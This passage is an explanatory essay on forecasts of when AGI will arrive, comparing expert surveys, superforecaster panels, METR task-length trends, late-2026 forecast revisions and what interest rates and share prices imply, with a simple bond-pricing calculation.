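The figure that sceptics quote most comes from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods rather than dates, so a researcher could be one of the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030 with the help of something new. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, for example, was only just becoming widespread when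 the survey came out. The result counts most against forecasts that simply extend the 2025 methods.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as employing a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

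Headlines tend to omit the assumption that AGI comes this century. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it does, so their overall chance by 2039 was about 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. Their overall chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. On this definition of AGI, they would probably give it less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2030. Todd considers an estimate that low clearly overconfident, so they disagree with his claim as well as Amodei's.

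The same panel greatly underestimated near-term progress. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as on METR's older curve, the figure reached eight hours in November 2026.

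### The changes of November 2026

Two groups moved their forecasts sharply earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. In the AI Futures Project's update, Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers similar changes of mind, including that of the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

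The AI Futures Project's main number is that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This assumes that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Replacing 1.9 with the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would reduce AI's contribution to 1.08, and using the highest, 2.9, would raise it to about 2.5. The result also depends on the 80% figure, which is METR's guess.

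In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. The model, METR's estimate or both could be wrong. Suppose METR's method would produce a figure this high 60% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then move only to 20%. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model. They have a good case, since forecasts of something that has never happened rarely deserve 96% confidence, and someone who started at 20% would move to 60%. But they published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

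The hype problem also applies here in a milder form. The group extended several other trends as a check, and most pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. At least two of those trends are based on what AI companies or their employees report about their own productivity, and Lifland and colleagues admit these reports may be too optimistic.

Forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks well-known individuals, and only Todd among them moved his date earlier in 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including Kokotajlo, whose median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. People who were only repeating the industry's message would not have moved their forecasts later in 2025. But forecasters read one another's work and react to the same few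 results, so ten forecasts moving together amount to fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

Patel's change of view may be the most telling, because he had made one of the best cases for longer timelines. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible.

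### Why the dates differ by decades

The forecasts look less contradictory side by side.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | October 2023 | AI better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation automated | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
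| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI does AI research better than the best people | 2027 |

Part of the difference comes from the word "every". If there were 100 occupations and AI had a 99% chance of being good enough in each, independently, the chance that it was good enough in all of them would be only 37%. A single occupation that is hard to automate can delay AGI as the panel defines it for years, without delaying AI that only has to do AI research.

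People who expect the software feedback loop to take off see little difference between these milestones, while people who doubt it expect many years between the last row and the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of this question, in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it recently had in six. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters said 8%.

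The surveys are also old. Researchers who answered in October 2023 had not seen a reasoning model, and even the spring 2026 panel answered before AI solved hundreds of open problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from early that year, found that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, between the survey estimates and those of the boldest forecasters.

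Comparing a most likely year with a median adds to the confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues set their scenario in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, yet put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2031.

The remaining disagreement is about method. People who study AI forecasting full time mostly extend trends, which has worked well for predicting benchmark results. Superforecasters start from how often past predictions of upheaval came true, which makes them slow to recognize a real upheaval. Publishing machine learning papers gives no practice at either method. The outsiders' late dates deserve some weight as a warning that AI may take longer to do whole jobs. They deserve much less as estimates of when AI will master work that is easy to check, because outsiders have been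 wrong about that by years.

### What bond and share prices imply

Some economists look to financial markets instead, since traders lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher. People who expect AGI to make them far richer within ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and people who expect it to kill them by then have no reason to save. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

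The standard formula is

r = δ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, δ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. To keep things simple, take δ as 0 and θ as 1, so that the interest rate equals the growth rate. Growth of 2% then gives a rate of 2%, about what ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid in 2025.

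Now suppose traders think AGI may arrive in five years and raise growth to 30% a year from then on. If they give this a probability q, the fair price today of a bond that pays one dollar in ten years is

(1 − q) × e^(−0.2) + q × e^(−1.6)

Each exponent is the sum of ten annual growth rates, which is 10 × 2% in the ordinary case and 5 × 2% plus 5 × 30% in the other.

| Chance of AGI with explosive growth in five years | Ten-year interest rate |
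|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 6.7% |

An interest rate of about 2% suggests that traders did not put the chance of explosive growth by 2030 as high as 50%. It is weaker evidence against a 10% chance, because government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by 0.8 percentage points.

The calculation is about explosive growth, not AGI. If hospitals, regulators and customers take a decade to use a very capable AI, growth won't reach 30% in five years and rates needn't rise much. Traders may also be wrong. They have no special knowledge of AI, and people who do can't easily correct the price. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could bet against long-term bonds, but would have to wait years to be paid, and the money might matter little if AI had by then made everyone rich or killed everyone.

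Share prices are even harder to interpret, because shareholders care about profits. AI companies could be worth trillions of dollars even if their best product were only an excellent tool for programmers. Their shares could also fall just before AGI if investors expected governments to restrict it, or competition to push the price of AI down to the cost of the chips. The share falls of autumn 2026 are therefore poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.
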